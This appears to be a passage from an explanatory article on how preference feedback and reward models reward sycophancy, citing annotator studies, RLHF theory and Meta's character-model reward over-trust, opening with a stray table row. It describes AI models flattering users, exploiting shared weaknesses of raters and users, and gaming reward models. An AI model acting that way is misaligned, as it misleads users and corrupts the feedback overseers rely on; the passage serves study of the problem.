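| Over-trust | stops general approval from counting as a reason to imitate the log | the most direct remedy | no help by itself, since DPO can push a single verdict very far |

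A developer can find wrong labels by having a program check facts such as whether a booking went through. Short-sighted labels take longer to identify, for example by asking users about a piece of advice weeks later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Comparisons reward flattery too

The problem also arises when people compare answers instead of giving a thumbs up or down. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that a 2023 study, also led by Sharma, found that annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. *Via Negativa* argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve this, because agreement with the user is easy to notice and correlates with perceived quality. Model judges can have a similar weakness. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues described earlier, direct comparisons favoured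 flattering answers more than separate scores did.

The bias can carry over into reward models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains theoretically how comparisons can produce a biased reward, which training then amplifies. It proposes preventing training from making the model agree with users more often, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce.

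Over-trust in a reward can also occur when the reward comes from comparisons. For the twelfth version of Meta's character model, the reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons. The reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%, while the model's use of emojis rose sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

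Paid annotators do have one advantage over users as judges. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. With a user, it may be able to draw on the whole conversation and stored memories. Comparisons made by users would therefore lack this advantage.
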